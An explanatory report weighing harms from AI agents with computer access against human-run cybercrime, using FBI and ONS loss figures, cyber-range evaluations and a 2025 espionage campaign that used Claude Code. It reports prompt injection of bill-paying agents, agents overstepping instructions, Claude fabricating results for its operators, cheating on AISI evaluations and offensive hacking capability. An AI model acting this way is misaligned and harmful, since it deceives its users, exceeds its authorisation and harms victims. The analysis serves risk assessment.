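# Realistic harms from AI agents with computer access, compared with human-run cybercrime

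## What is an AI agent with computer access, and how could it do harm?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can take an instruction like "pay this month's bills", work out what that involves, open the emails, log in to the accounts and send the payments. Companies sell agents for office work, programming, shopping and personal finance. Because an agent can operate the same programs as a person, it can in principle also commit the same cybercrimes.

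Definitions of an AI agent vary. The programmer Simon Willison defines one as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US government's standards institute, NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to the 30 widely used products it catalogues. Each had to make at least three tool calls unaided towards a broadly stated goal, cope with vague instructions, do most of the task without its user, and be able to change things on a computer as well as look at them.

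### The loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and images and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model outputs a request, such as opening a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or a question for the user.

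*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent filing travel expenses. The employer's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it asks whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. Nobody scripted that step. Agents are useful because they can work out such steps themselves, but this is also a good part of the danger, because the person who sets the goal may not foresee or want the steps the agent takes.

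The record is the other weak point because text from web pages, emails and documents enters it alongside the user's instructions. A model has no reliable way to tell real content from commands that an outsider has hidden in that text, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its reply to the NIST notice.

Computer access means the programs, accounts, files and network connections an agent can use, whether someone granted them or the agent gained them itself. In Staufer and colleagues' catalogue of 30 agents, browser agents click, type and move between pages, command-line agents edit files and run commands, and many of the agents sold to businesses update customer records directly. Twenty of the 30 support the same standard for connecting to outside tools, so an agent that starts with one kind of access can often gain more with little effort from its owner.

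### Permissions: an agent that pays the bills

Suppose a family asks an agent to pay its household bills. Each month the agent searches the inbox for bills, compares each with the previous one, checks the bank balance, pays, files the receipt and reports back. If the electricity bill is double the usual amount, the agent asks the family before paying. Companies already offer something close to this. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) lists paying bills and moving money among the things AI can do for a consumer. To do all this, the agent might have the permissions below.

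| Permission | Use in paying bills | Possible result of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Find the bills | Medical, legal and tax letters reach a stranger |
| See balances and transactions | Check that there is enough money | Someone learns the family's income, debts and habits, though no money moves |
| Send payments | Pay the supplier | Money goes to the wrong person, or too much goes to the right one |
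| Send email | Query a bill | People who trust the family receive false messages in its name |
| Use the city's tax account | Pay the property tax | The city holds a false address or a false declaration |
| Hold the bank password | Log in as the customer | Anything the customer could do at the bank |

An agent's permissions are like those that phone owners grant to apps. *AgentBound* (2025) breaks 16 uses of agents into technical actions and matches each action to the closest Android permission. Looking something up online, for example, corresponds to permission to use the internet. Security engineers recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The bill-paying agent should be able to read bills but not ten years of family letters.

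The right set of permissions is harder to define than the principle suggests, because it depends on the user and the situation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research systems and five commercial agents, starts from this problem. One family might let an agent pay any electricity bill but no plumber, while another might want to approve everything over $50.

The clearest distinction in the table is between reading and acting, and banks make the same distinction. Quartz (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT's link to bank accounts reaches more than 12,000 institutions and lets the chatbot analyse balances and debts but not move money. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).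 Approved connections can still read balances.

The banks also have a financial reason to refuse agents access, so their refusal alone doesn't prove that agents are dangerous. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Agents that moved customers' idle cash to better accounts would cost these banks a lot of money.

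An agent with a customer's bank username and password can do anything the customer can do with the account, not just read it. Some customers give their agents these details, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Banks usually flag and block the agents' activity, a banking source said in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), but they cannot treat a transaction as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Bank of America has told its customers to stop sharing their passwords, according to *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026). Such use still seems uncommon. Schwab blocks Meta's assistant Muse dozens of times a week, and Schwab's chief executive thinks few people use agents for their finances yet.

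Permissions can also carry conditions. Anthropic's products let a user mark each kind of action as always allowed, allowed after approval, or blocked, so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before inviting anyone. Practice varied across the industry at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that stopped for approval before logins and payments, and one, Perplexity's Comet, that kept working without user involvement once started.

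Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common such checks are. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents running on its models, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. The sample covers one company's customers, Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to household banking. They also don't show how oversight changes with experience. New users of Anthropic's programming agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching to some extent.

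### From access to loss

A harm pathway, or route, leads from access to an action on a system or person, and then to a loss that someone suffers. In a $900 payment from the family's account to a stranger, the access is the bank login and the action is the payment order. A loss follows only if the payment goes through and nobody gets the money back. The bank may hold the order, the family may notice it the same evening, or the receiving bank may freeze the stranger's account. A thief with a working login still has to turn it into money he can spend, which criminals call cashing out and often fail to do.

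So a headline about an agent "inside" a bank account describes an early step toward harm. How many steps remain depends on the target. When the target is money, the loss comes late, and banks have several chances to stop it. Tampering with official records, such as the registers and files that governments and courts rely on, causes harm when someone acts on a false entry or needs a file that no longer exists, and a good backup can undo much of that. Personal data leaves the least room to stop or undo the harm, because copying a medical file can't be reversed, and some people would count the exposure itself as the loss, whether or not a blackmailer or fraudster ever uses the file.

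### Who or what sends the agent wrong

The same $900 can leave the account in four ways, and each calls for a different defence.

A directed agent follows instructions from a criminal or a hostile state. In this case, a thief who already has the family's login tells his own agent to empty the account. Tighter permissions on the family's agent would not help, because that agent is not involved.

A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that follows instructions an outsider has planted in something it reads. Engineers call this technique prompt injection. For example, a family's agent might open an email that looks like a bill, find a hidden command in it, and pay a stranger. The outsider gains only the powers the family has given the agent, so permissions matter a great deal.

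An overstepping agent carries out a legitimate task by means nobody authorised. An agent told never to miss a due date might find the account short and borrow the $900. In a milder example from Anthropic's reply to NIST, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all that fit either. Nothing malfunctioned, nobody attacked, and the agent stayed within its permissions. Anthropic argues that existing government security frameworks have no category for such a failure, because they are designed around either an outside attacker or a person misusing the system on purpose.

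A self-directed agent pursues a harmful goal that no person gave it. It might divert the family's money to pay for the computers it runs on. NIST's notice lists something similar, models that nobody has tampered with but that "pursue misaligned objectives".

These kinds are harder to tell apart in a bank's logs than in theory. Dunya News, citing Axios, reported that some agents had tried to take actions in customers' accounts that appeared independent of the customers' instructions. That could be hijacking, overstepping, something worse, or a customer who forgot what he had asked for. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what its user authorised, a problem bankers discussed at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The research also has a gap, because NIST's notice explicitly excludes the use of agents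 to carry out cyberattacks, so much of what experts write about "agent security" does not cover criminals' own agents.

### How to judge whether a route is feasible

For any route to harm, it helps to know whether people already use it, how far agents have been seen to get, and which step is hardest. If the family's agent tries to make a payment in late 2026, the hardest step is the action itself, making the payment, at least at the large US banks, which refuse payment orders from any outside agent they detect.

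Public evidence about agents comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Harm documented: someone has suffered a confirmed loss and an agent carried out a main step towards it. A bank's confirmation that an agent had sent a family's savings to a thief, and that the money was gone, would meet this standard.
- Access documented: agents have reached real systems or accounts, but nobody has confirmed a loss. The October reports of unvetted agents in American bank accounts belong here.
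- Shown in tests: researchers have had an agent carry out the route, or its main steps, under controlled conditions. NIST's own staff have demonstrated the hijacking of agents in this way.
- Argued only: someone has given reasons to expect the harm but has not demonstrated it. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned, for example, that agents could drain enough cheap deposits to weaken the banks' ability to lend.

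A grade is based on public information, so it can understate or overstate the threat. Victims keep quiet about losses, which lowers the grade. A test may leave out the fraud team that would have stopped the agent in practice, which makes a route look easier than it is. A high grade also doesn't mean the harm is common, since one confirmed case is enough for a high grade.

Uplift is the harm done with AI beyond what the same people would have done without it. It can be small even when AI is involved in every crime. Suppose a gang that steals $1 million a year with false invoices starts using agents for every invoice and steals $1.2 million a year. Agents are now involved in all of the thefts, but the uplift is $200,000 a year. If the agents only save the gang some work and it steals the same amount as before, the uplift is zero. Nobody can observe what the gang would have stolen without agents,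 so any estimate of uplift depends on a comparison with earlier years or similar gangs. Uplift is harder to apply to agents that no criminal directs. When an agent pays a family's bills, for example, the fair comparison is with the family paying them itself, which would also sometimes send money to the wrong people.

Human-run cybercrime, in which people plan and carry out the main steps, is therefore the natural yardstick. Its losses are large enough that police forces publish yearly totals. Over decades, thieves have learned which methods make money, and banks and record-keepers have learned which defences work. If human thieves rarely get money out past a certain check, an agent that is only faster at breaking in will usually be stopped there too. Criminals' choices are also informative. In March 2026 Anthropic judged that most attackers still earned more from phishing, which tricks people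 with false messages, and from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays, than they would from attacking AI agents. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in playing down the risk, but it also expected this to change as companies entrust more to agents.

The record of human crime is a better guide to the checks that stop criminals than to the crimes people never thought worth committing. People avoid some crimes only because the work is too tedious for the money, such as searching ten thousand inboxes for one useful message. A cheap agent that runs in many copies could make those crimes worthwhile.

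## What does human-run cybercrime already do?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people in the United States report online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), fraud, in which criminals lie to their victims, accounts for 45% of complaints and 85% of losses. Offences the FBI groups as "cyber threats", which are closer to what most people mean by hacking, account for about 1% of complaints and 2.5% of losses.

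### Losses by type of crime

The table lists the six named types of crime with the highest losses, then three others that involve a break-in or often come before one. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

| Type | What happens | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | The victim puts money into a false investment, mostly in cryptocurrency | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
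| Business email compromise | A criminal posing as a colleague or supplier gets a firm to pay him | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support fraud | A criminal poses as technical support or customer service | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | Someone copies, steals or uses a person's confidential data | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | A false partner, friend or relative asks for money | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
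| Government impersonation | A criminal poses as an official to collect money | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Data breach | A criminal breaks into an organisation's computers for confidential information | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 |
| Phishing | A false message asks for passwords or financial details | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | A criminal locks a victim's files until he pays | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

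The FBI files each complaint under a single type. A false-invoice scam that began with a phishing email is probably filed as business email compromise, so the $216 million listed under phishing is a poor measure of the damage phishing causes.

The FBI also uses labels that apply across crime types, including one for complaints that mention AI and one for cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency label applies to any complaint that mentions virtual currency, and those complaints account for $11.4 billion in losses. The law firm Alston & Bird describes that sum as losses to cryptocurrency scams, which is narrower than the FBI's definition. The same money already appears under investment fraud and the other types, so adding it to them would count it twice.

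### Deception and intrusion

The FBI counts five offences as cyber threats: ransomware, data breaches, malware (harmful software), botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. Together they cost victims $518 million. Fraud cost 34 times as much, and even SIM swaps usually work by deceiving the phone company.

The line between intrusion and fraud is blurry, though. Business email compromise can start with a break-in to an email account, and the FBI puts personal data breaches in neither group. But counting all losses from these two crimes as intrusion would still leave fraud at $14.7 billion, three times the $4.9 billion for intrusion.

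Investment fraud, the costliest cybercrime in America, also explains much of the recent growth in losses. Reported losses to it rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, while losses to business email compromise stayed close to $3 billion a year. Cryptocurrency investment scams, which take a long time and a lot of conversation, accounted for $7.2 billion of the 2025 total. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and rely on the forced labour of trafficking victims.

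### Figures from outside the United States

The ONS, Britain's statistics office, interviews people at home about crimes they have experienced, so its figures include crimes that victims didn't report to the police. From interviews in the year to June 2026, it estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud and 817,000 of computer misuse, meaning hacking and viruses, against people in England and Wales. Fraud was 34% higher than in the survey for the year to March 2017, while computer misuse was 54% lower.

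Most British frauds involve far less money than the average complaint to the FBI, which involved $20,699. In its survey for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that 70% of incidents where the victim lost money involved less than £250 and only 1% involved £10,000 or more. Victims got everything back in 70% of cases. The most common kind of fraud was the misuse of bank or card details, and victim and offender had no contact in 79% of frauds.

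These findings are compatible because most frauds are small thefts that a bank refunds, while a much smaller number of long deceptions take most of the money. But the findings limit the claim that deception matters more than intrusion. A thief may have got someone's card details from a break-in to a shop's computers years earlier, and the statistics count only the fraud. Some losses recorded as fraud therefore began as intrusions, and nobody knows how many.

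The household survey leaves out businesses. In a 2024 Home Office survey, 27% of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous year, most often through fake invoices. A third survey, for 2025 to 2026, found that 19% of businesses had been victims of cybercrime. The definitions differ, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) also describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime in the European Union. Europol, the EU's police agency, still treats ransomware as a dominant threat and observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. The FBI's ransomware total is tiny by comparison, largely because of what its figures leave out.

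### What reported losses leave out

Most victims never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including unreported losses. It multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 because earlier research had found that only 14% of financial fraud victims told the authorities.

This calculation assumes that victims who don't report lost as much on average as those who do. They probably lost a lot less, since few people would write to the FBI about a $200 card theft that the bank has already refunded. The federation also multiplies the whole IC3 total, which includes business email compromise, and a reporting rate for fraud victims may not apply to companies. Almost $1.6 billion of the total comes from complainants abroad, whose losses don't belong in an American estimate. Direct losses are probably well above $21 billion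 and well below $148 billion.

Some victims don't report the crime because they don't know they are victims. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not realised it was fraud.

Fraud costs society more than the money stolen. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026), written for the British Home Office, estimates that fraud cost England and Wales £14.4 billion in a year. Fraud against individuals made up £9.2 billion of this, of which £3.2 billion was money the victims lost. The rest included £1.9 billion for emotional harm, £1.1 billion for lost work and £0.9 billion for health care, as well as spending by banks, police and courts.

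Emotional harm is the hardest of these to price. To estimate the cost of fear, anxiety and depression, Cornwell and Watkins multiplied the chance that a victim suffers each one by how much it lowers quality of life, how long it lasts, and the value of a year in full health, which the government sets at £70,000. They left out other kinds of distress because they lacked data. Their estimate of stolen money is also likely to be low, because they counted every loss above £40,000 as £60,000, which would miss much of the damage from large investment frauds.

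Most of the cost of fraud to businesses comes from preventing it. Cornwell and Watkins attribute £5.2 billion in costs to fraud against firms, of which £4.2 billion is for prevention and £0.8 billion is for the consequences of the frauds themselves. If AI agents made fraud attempts cheaper and more common, firms could pay more even if criminals stole no more.

Money is the wrong measure of harm for some crimes. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 each. A ranking by dollar losses would put this crime near the bottom. The cryptocurrency operation likewise referred 38 of the 3,780 people it contacted to specialists for suicide intervention.

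The reported figure is least reliable for ransomware. The $32 million normally excludes lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as fees for outside experts to repair the damage, so a factory that stopped work for a month and refused to pay the ransom could add nothing to the total. Some victims don't state a loss, and others report to an FBI field office, so the IC3 count doesn't include them.

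Even so, correcting the figure probably wouldn't overturn the ranking. If ransomware cost a hundred times what victims reported, the total would be $3.2 billion, about the same as business email compromise. Ransomware's true cost would have to be more than 500 times the reported one for the cyber threats together to match reported fraud, and fraud has unreported costs too.

Criminals used to avoid attacks that might kill someone because they feared the police, according to Doyle and Moschetta's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a chapter published by the UN's crime research institute. They write that disrupting essential services, such as by shutting down a hospital, has since become common. Intrusion may well do more harm to public services than fraud does, regardless of which causes larger financial losses.

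Year-to-year changes need similar caution. In England and Wales, survey estimates of computer misuse fell 32% in the year to March 2025 and rose 23% in the year to June 2026. Fraud reports from the banking industry rose 79% in the latest year, which the ONS attributes mainly to the reporting service working more closely with banks. A sudden rise in reported crime is therefore weak evidence that criminals have found a better tool.

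### Specialists and their customers

Cybercriminals do not need to know how to carry out a whole crime, because they can buy most of the parts. Doyle and Moschetta trace this to a shift over more than a decade, as technically skilled criminals went from carrying out attacks themselves to selling services to others. These services, which range from writing malware to negotiating ransoms, are usually called cybercrime-as-a-service.

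Europol describes a market with several kinds of specialist:

- Access brokers sell working logins to other people's computer systems.
- Toolmakers sell or rent malware. Ransomware developers provide the software and the brand, and "affiliates" use them to attack victims. The developers compete for affiliates, much as legitimate software companies compete for customers.
- Data sellers trade in card numbers and personal details. A thief who has finished with stolen data often sells it on, so the same victim may suffer several frauds by different people.
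- Launderers hide where money came from. One service, Cryptomixer, had processed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016 when police shut it down in November 2025.

Other suppliers provide the ordinary equipment that frauds depend on. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who rented out phone numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries. Their equipment held 40,000 SIM cards, and customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. The customers included fraudsters, extortionists and migrant smugglers.

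Stolen data connects the different parts of the cybercrime market. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes data as a means of attack, a target and a by-product. An intruder who earns only a small fee can therefore supply the data for a fraud that costs its victim a very large sum.

An individual offender needs much less technical skill than the crime as a whole requires. Beginners can find tutorials, recruiters and suppliers on criminal forums, but they still need starting money and suppliers who won't rob them. Administrators of criminal marketplaces often disappear with their users' funds, and Europol reports widespread mistrust among the users who remain. Many sellers have moved to smaller sites that vet their members, which presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get in.

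Specialisation also gives the police good targets, since one supplier may serve thousands of criminals, but the effect of shutting one down often doesn't last. When police close a large forum, successors tend to appear within weeks, sometimes run by the same people.

A directed agent would not have to perform every step of a crime, because its criminal owner could use this market to buy the steps it was bad at. A test in which an agent fails halfway is therefore less reassuring than it looks. But an agent that can write malware or break into a network offers its owner something he could already buy, so the uplift would depend on whether the agent was cheaper, better, or less likely to steal his money than a human specialist.

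The larger gain may come from replacing labour. Criminals can write a tool once and sell it to hundreds of customers, but in an investment fraud someone has to talk to each victim. Criminals running scam compounds in Southeast Asia get this labour by holding people captive.

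## How well can AI agents break into computer systems?

Breaking into computer systems also takes labour, and people who can do it are scarcer and better paid than people who talk to fraud victims. AI agents can now do much of this work. The best models of 2026 can take over a small, weakly protected company network without human help once somebody gets them onto it. There is much less public evidence about how they fare against a company whose security staff notice and respond.

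### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has agents attack simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. To take full control of it, an agent must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

No model took over the network until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

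AISI's later results appear in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and in findings that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Results published | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
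| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 |

Each model made only ten attempts, so chance could explain the difference between six and eight takeovers, but not the difference between none and eight.

Agents do worse on the institute's two other ranges. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and only the newer Mythos Preview has completed it, in three of ten attempts. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but has some basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July. Basic protections therefore help, but they didn't stop Opus 5 from reaching step 22 of 23 on its best attempt.

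In all of these ranges, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, so it skips the first step of a break-in. A criminal can also skip that step by buying a working login from an access broker, so the lack of defenders is a more important limitation. The ranges record alarms, but nobody acts on them, and the agent isn't penalized for setting them off. In a real company, a security team might disconnect the affected machine long before step 32. The institute rightly concludes only that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them.

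AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

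Some of these scores may flatter the models. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Agents against professional testers

Simulated networks always have a way in because their designers build one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a real network, which belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to search it for weaknesses for at least ten hours. They gave the same job to six existing AI agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent they had designed for this kind of work. Both people and agents scored more points for weaknesses that were serious, hard to find or hard to exploit.

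One version of ARTEMIS, which ran on a mixture of models, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, 9 of them real. The other version, which ran on GPT-5 alone, came seventh, with 6 real weaknesses out of 11. The existing agents did much worse. The best beat two professionals, and three found nothing, two because they refused the task.

The study's abstract reports that ARTEMIS placed second and that it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but these figures belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 version still beat half the professionals for less than a third of the price, so the agents were already good value at the end of 2025.

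False alarms were the agents' most obvious weakness. Eight of the ten professionals reported none, while ARTEMIS in one case reported a successful login that had failed. False alarms damage a legitimate tester's credibility with the client. For a criminal they mostly waste time, although someone has to notice that the agent is wrong.

ARTEMIS also struggled with software designed for a mouse and screen. It missed a serious weakness that eight professionals found in a machine they controlled through such an interface. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its web page. It could also pursue up to eight leads at once, whereas one professional noted a promising weakness and never went back to it.

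Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed. With enough help it found all four. Its main problem was therefore recognising weaknesses, and a person who gave it hints could get much better results.

The university's network had ordinary protections, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals had less time than the one or two weeks that most such tests last, and ten people are too few for a reliable ranking. So the study is good evidence that agents can find real weaknesses in a real network, but weak evidence that they could have exploited them unnoticed.

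A researcher watched each session, and the agents stayed within the systems they had permission to test. But in August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker without a stolen password usually needs a flaw in the target's software and a working way to exploit it. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, found a large advance in exploiting flaws and a less certain one in finding them.

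Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good were looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

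Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect greater spending on the search, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to finding flaws. If companies had spent as much on searching with older models, they might have found many of the same ones.

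The organisations that used Mythos Preview disagreed about how good it was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they already had. Both assessments could be right, because the earlier tools may have left little in curl to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

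A later test by Anthropic gives somewhat better evidence because each model searched the same open-source software. Claude Opus 4.8 found flaws in 38.5% of the targets, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in 80%. So models do seem to have become better at finding flaws, at least in software already known to contain some. The two best models differed much more at exploiting flaws, with Mythos 5 producing 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 only four. In a separate test with known Firefox flaws, and without some of the browser's usual defences, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, Opus 5 in 131 and Opus 4.8 in 22.

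For ordinary crime, the ability to exploit flaws may matter more than the ability to discover them. Many organisations run outdated software with publicly known flaws, so criminals can attack them without finding new ones. Faster exploitation also leaves organisations less time to install a security update after a flaw becomes known.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

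Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, is weaker evidence of its ability than it appears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

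In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a new flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which is about hardened systems. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have got better results from the model.

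### The espionage campaign of 2025

Weaker models had already helped break into real organisations before these models appeared. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

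People chose the targets and made the main decisions, approving the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in between. In one example, Claude worked on getting into a system for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. One operator could therefore supervise several intrusions at once.

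The 80 to 90% figure shows that the group needed far fewer hours of skilled labour during the attacks than it would have without agents. But it may understate how much the operation depended on people, because a person's few minutes may include the most important decisions, and the group had also built the software that coordinated Claude's work. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the share.

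Claude also misled its operators by often exaggerating its findings and sometimes making up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The group had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had the same fault, and a year after the campaign, Anthropic found it in a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. When helping with the company's own research, that model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them.

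Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the campaign, especially the degree of autonomy, and the company gave them little to check. It named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that security firms often share to help others look for the same intruders. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude but not what it did with other tools. The company also sells Claude for cyber defence, and its report recommends that security teams use AI, so it had some reason to emphasise the agent's abilities. But it also made embarrassing admissions that don't help sell Claude, namely that spies used it and that it made things up.

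If Anthropic's account is broadly right, breaking into computer systems qualifies for the grade "access documented". Anthropic also says Claude extracted data from some of the victims, which would be a loss in itself, but no one else has publicly backed this claim in any detail. Criminals followed in 2026 with campaigns for money and personal data.

The campaign also suggests that test scores don't set an upper limit on what a model can do in a real attack. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that same month, could reliably complete only tasks that take an expert about 15 minutes. A model of roughly that strength, directed by skilled people, broke into several organisations that were presumably better protected than a test range.

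### From test scores to real danger

Test scores are most likely to overstate the danger to defended networks. The closest public test to a defended network is CyScenarioBench, in which Irregular simulates more and less careful employees, as well as security monitoring that responds to an attack. Irregular found that Astra completed 59% of its attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios, so an automated response does not reliably stop the best agents. But on Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, even though it had improved at nearly everything else. An agent that breaks in but can't stay hidden is much less useful against a company with an alert security team.

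Testers also make the model's task easier by choosing the target and switching off the model's safeguards. A criminal who uses a commercial model has to get past refusals and monitoring. Anthropic reports that one outside team spent about 100 hours trying to get Opus 5 to carry out a set of harmful cyber tasks with its safeguards on, and completed only one of them. OpenAI withholds Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities from most users.

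Such restrictions only delay the spread of these abilities, because criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as the first Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. In another July evaluation, with its American counterpart, AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

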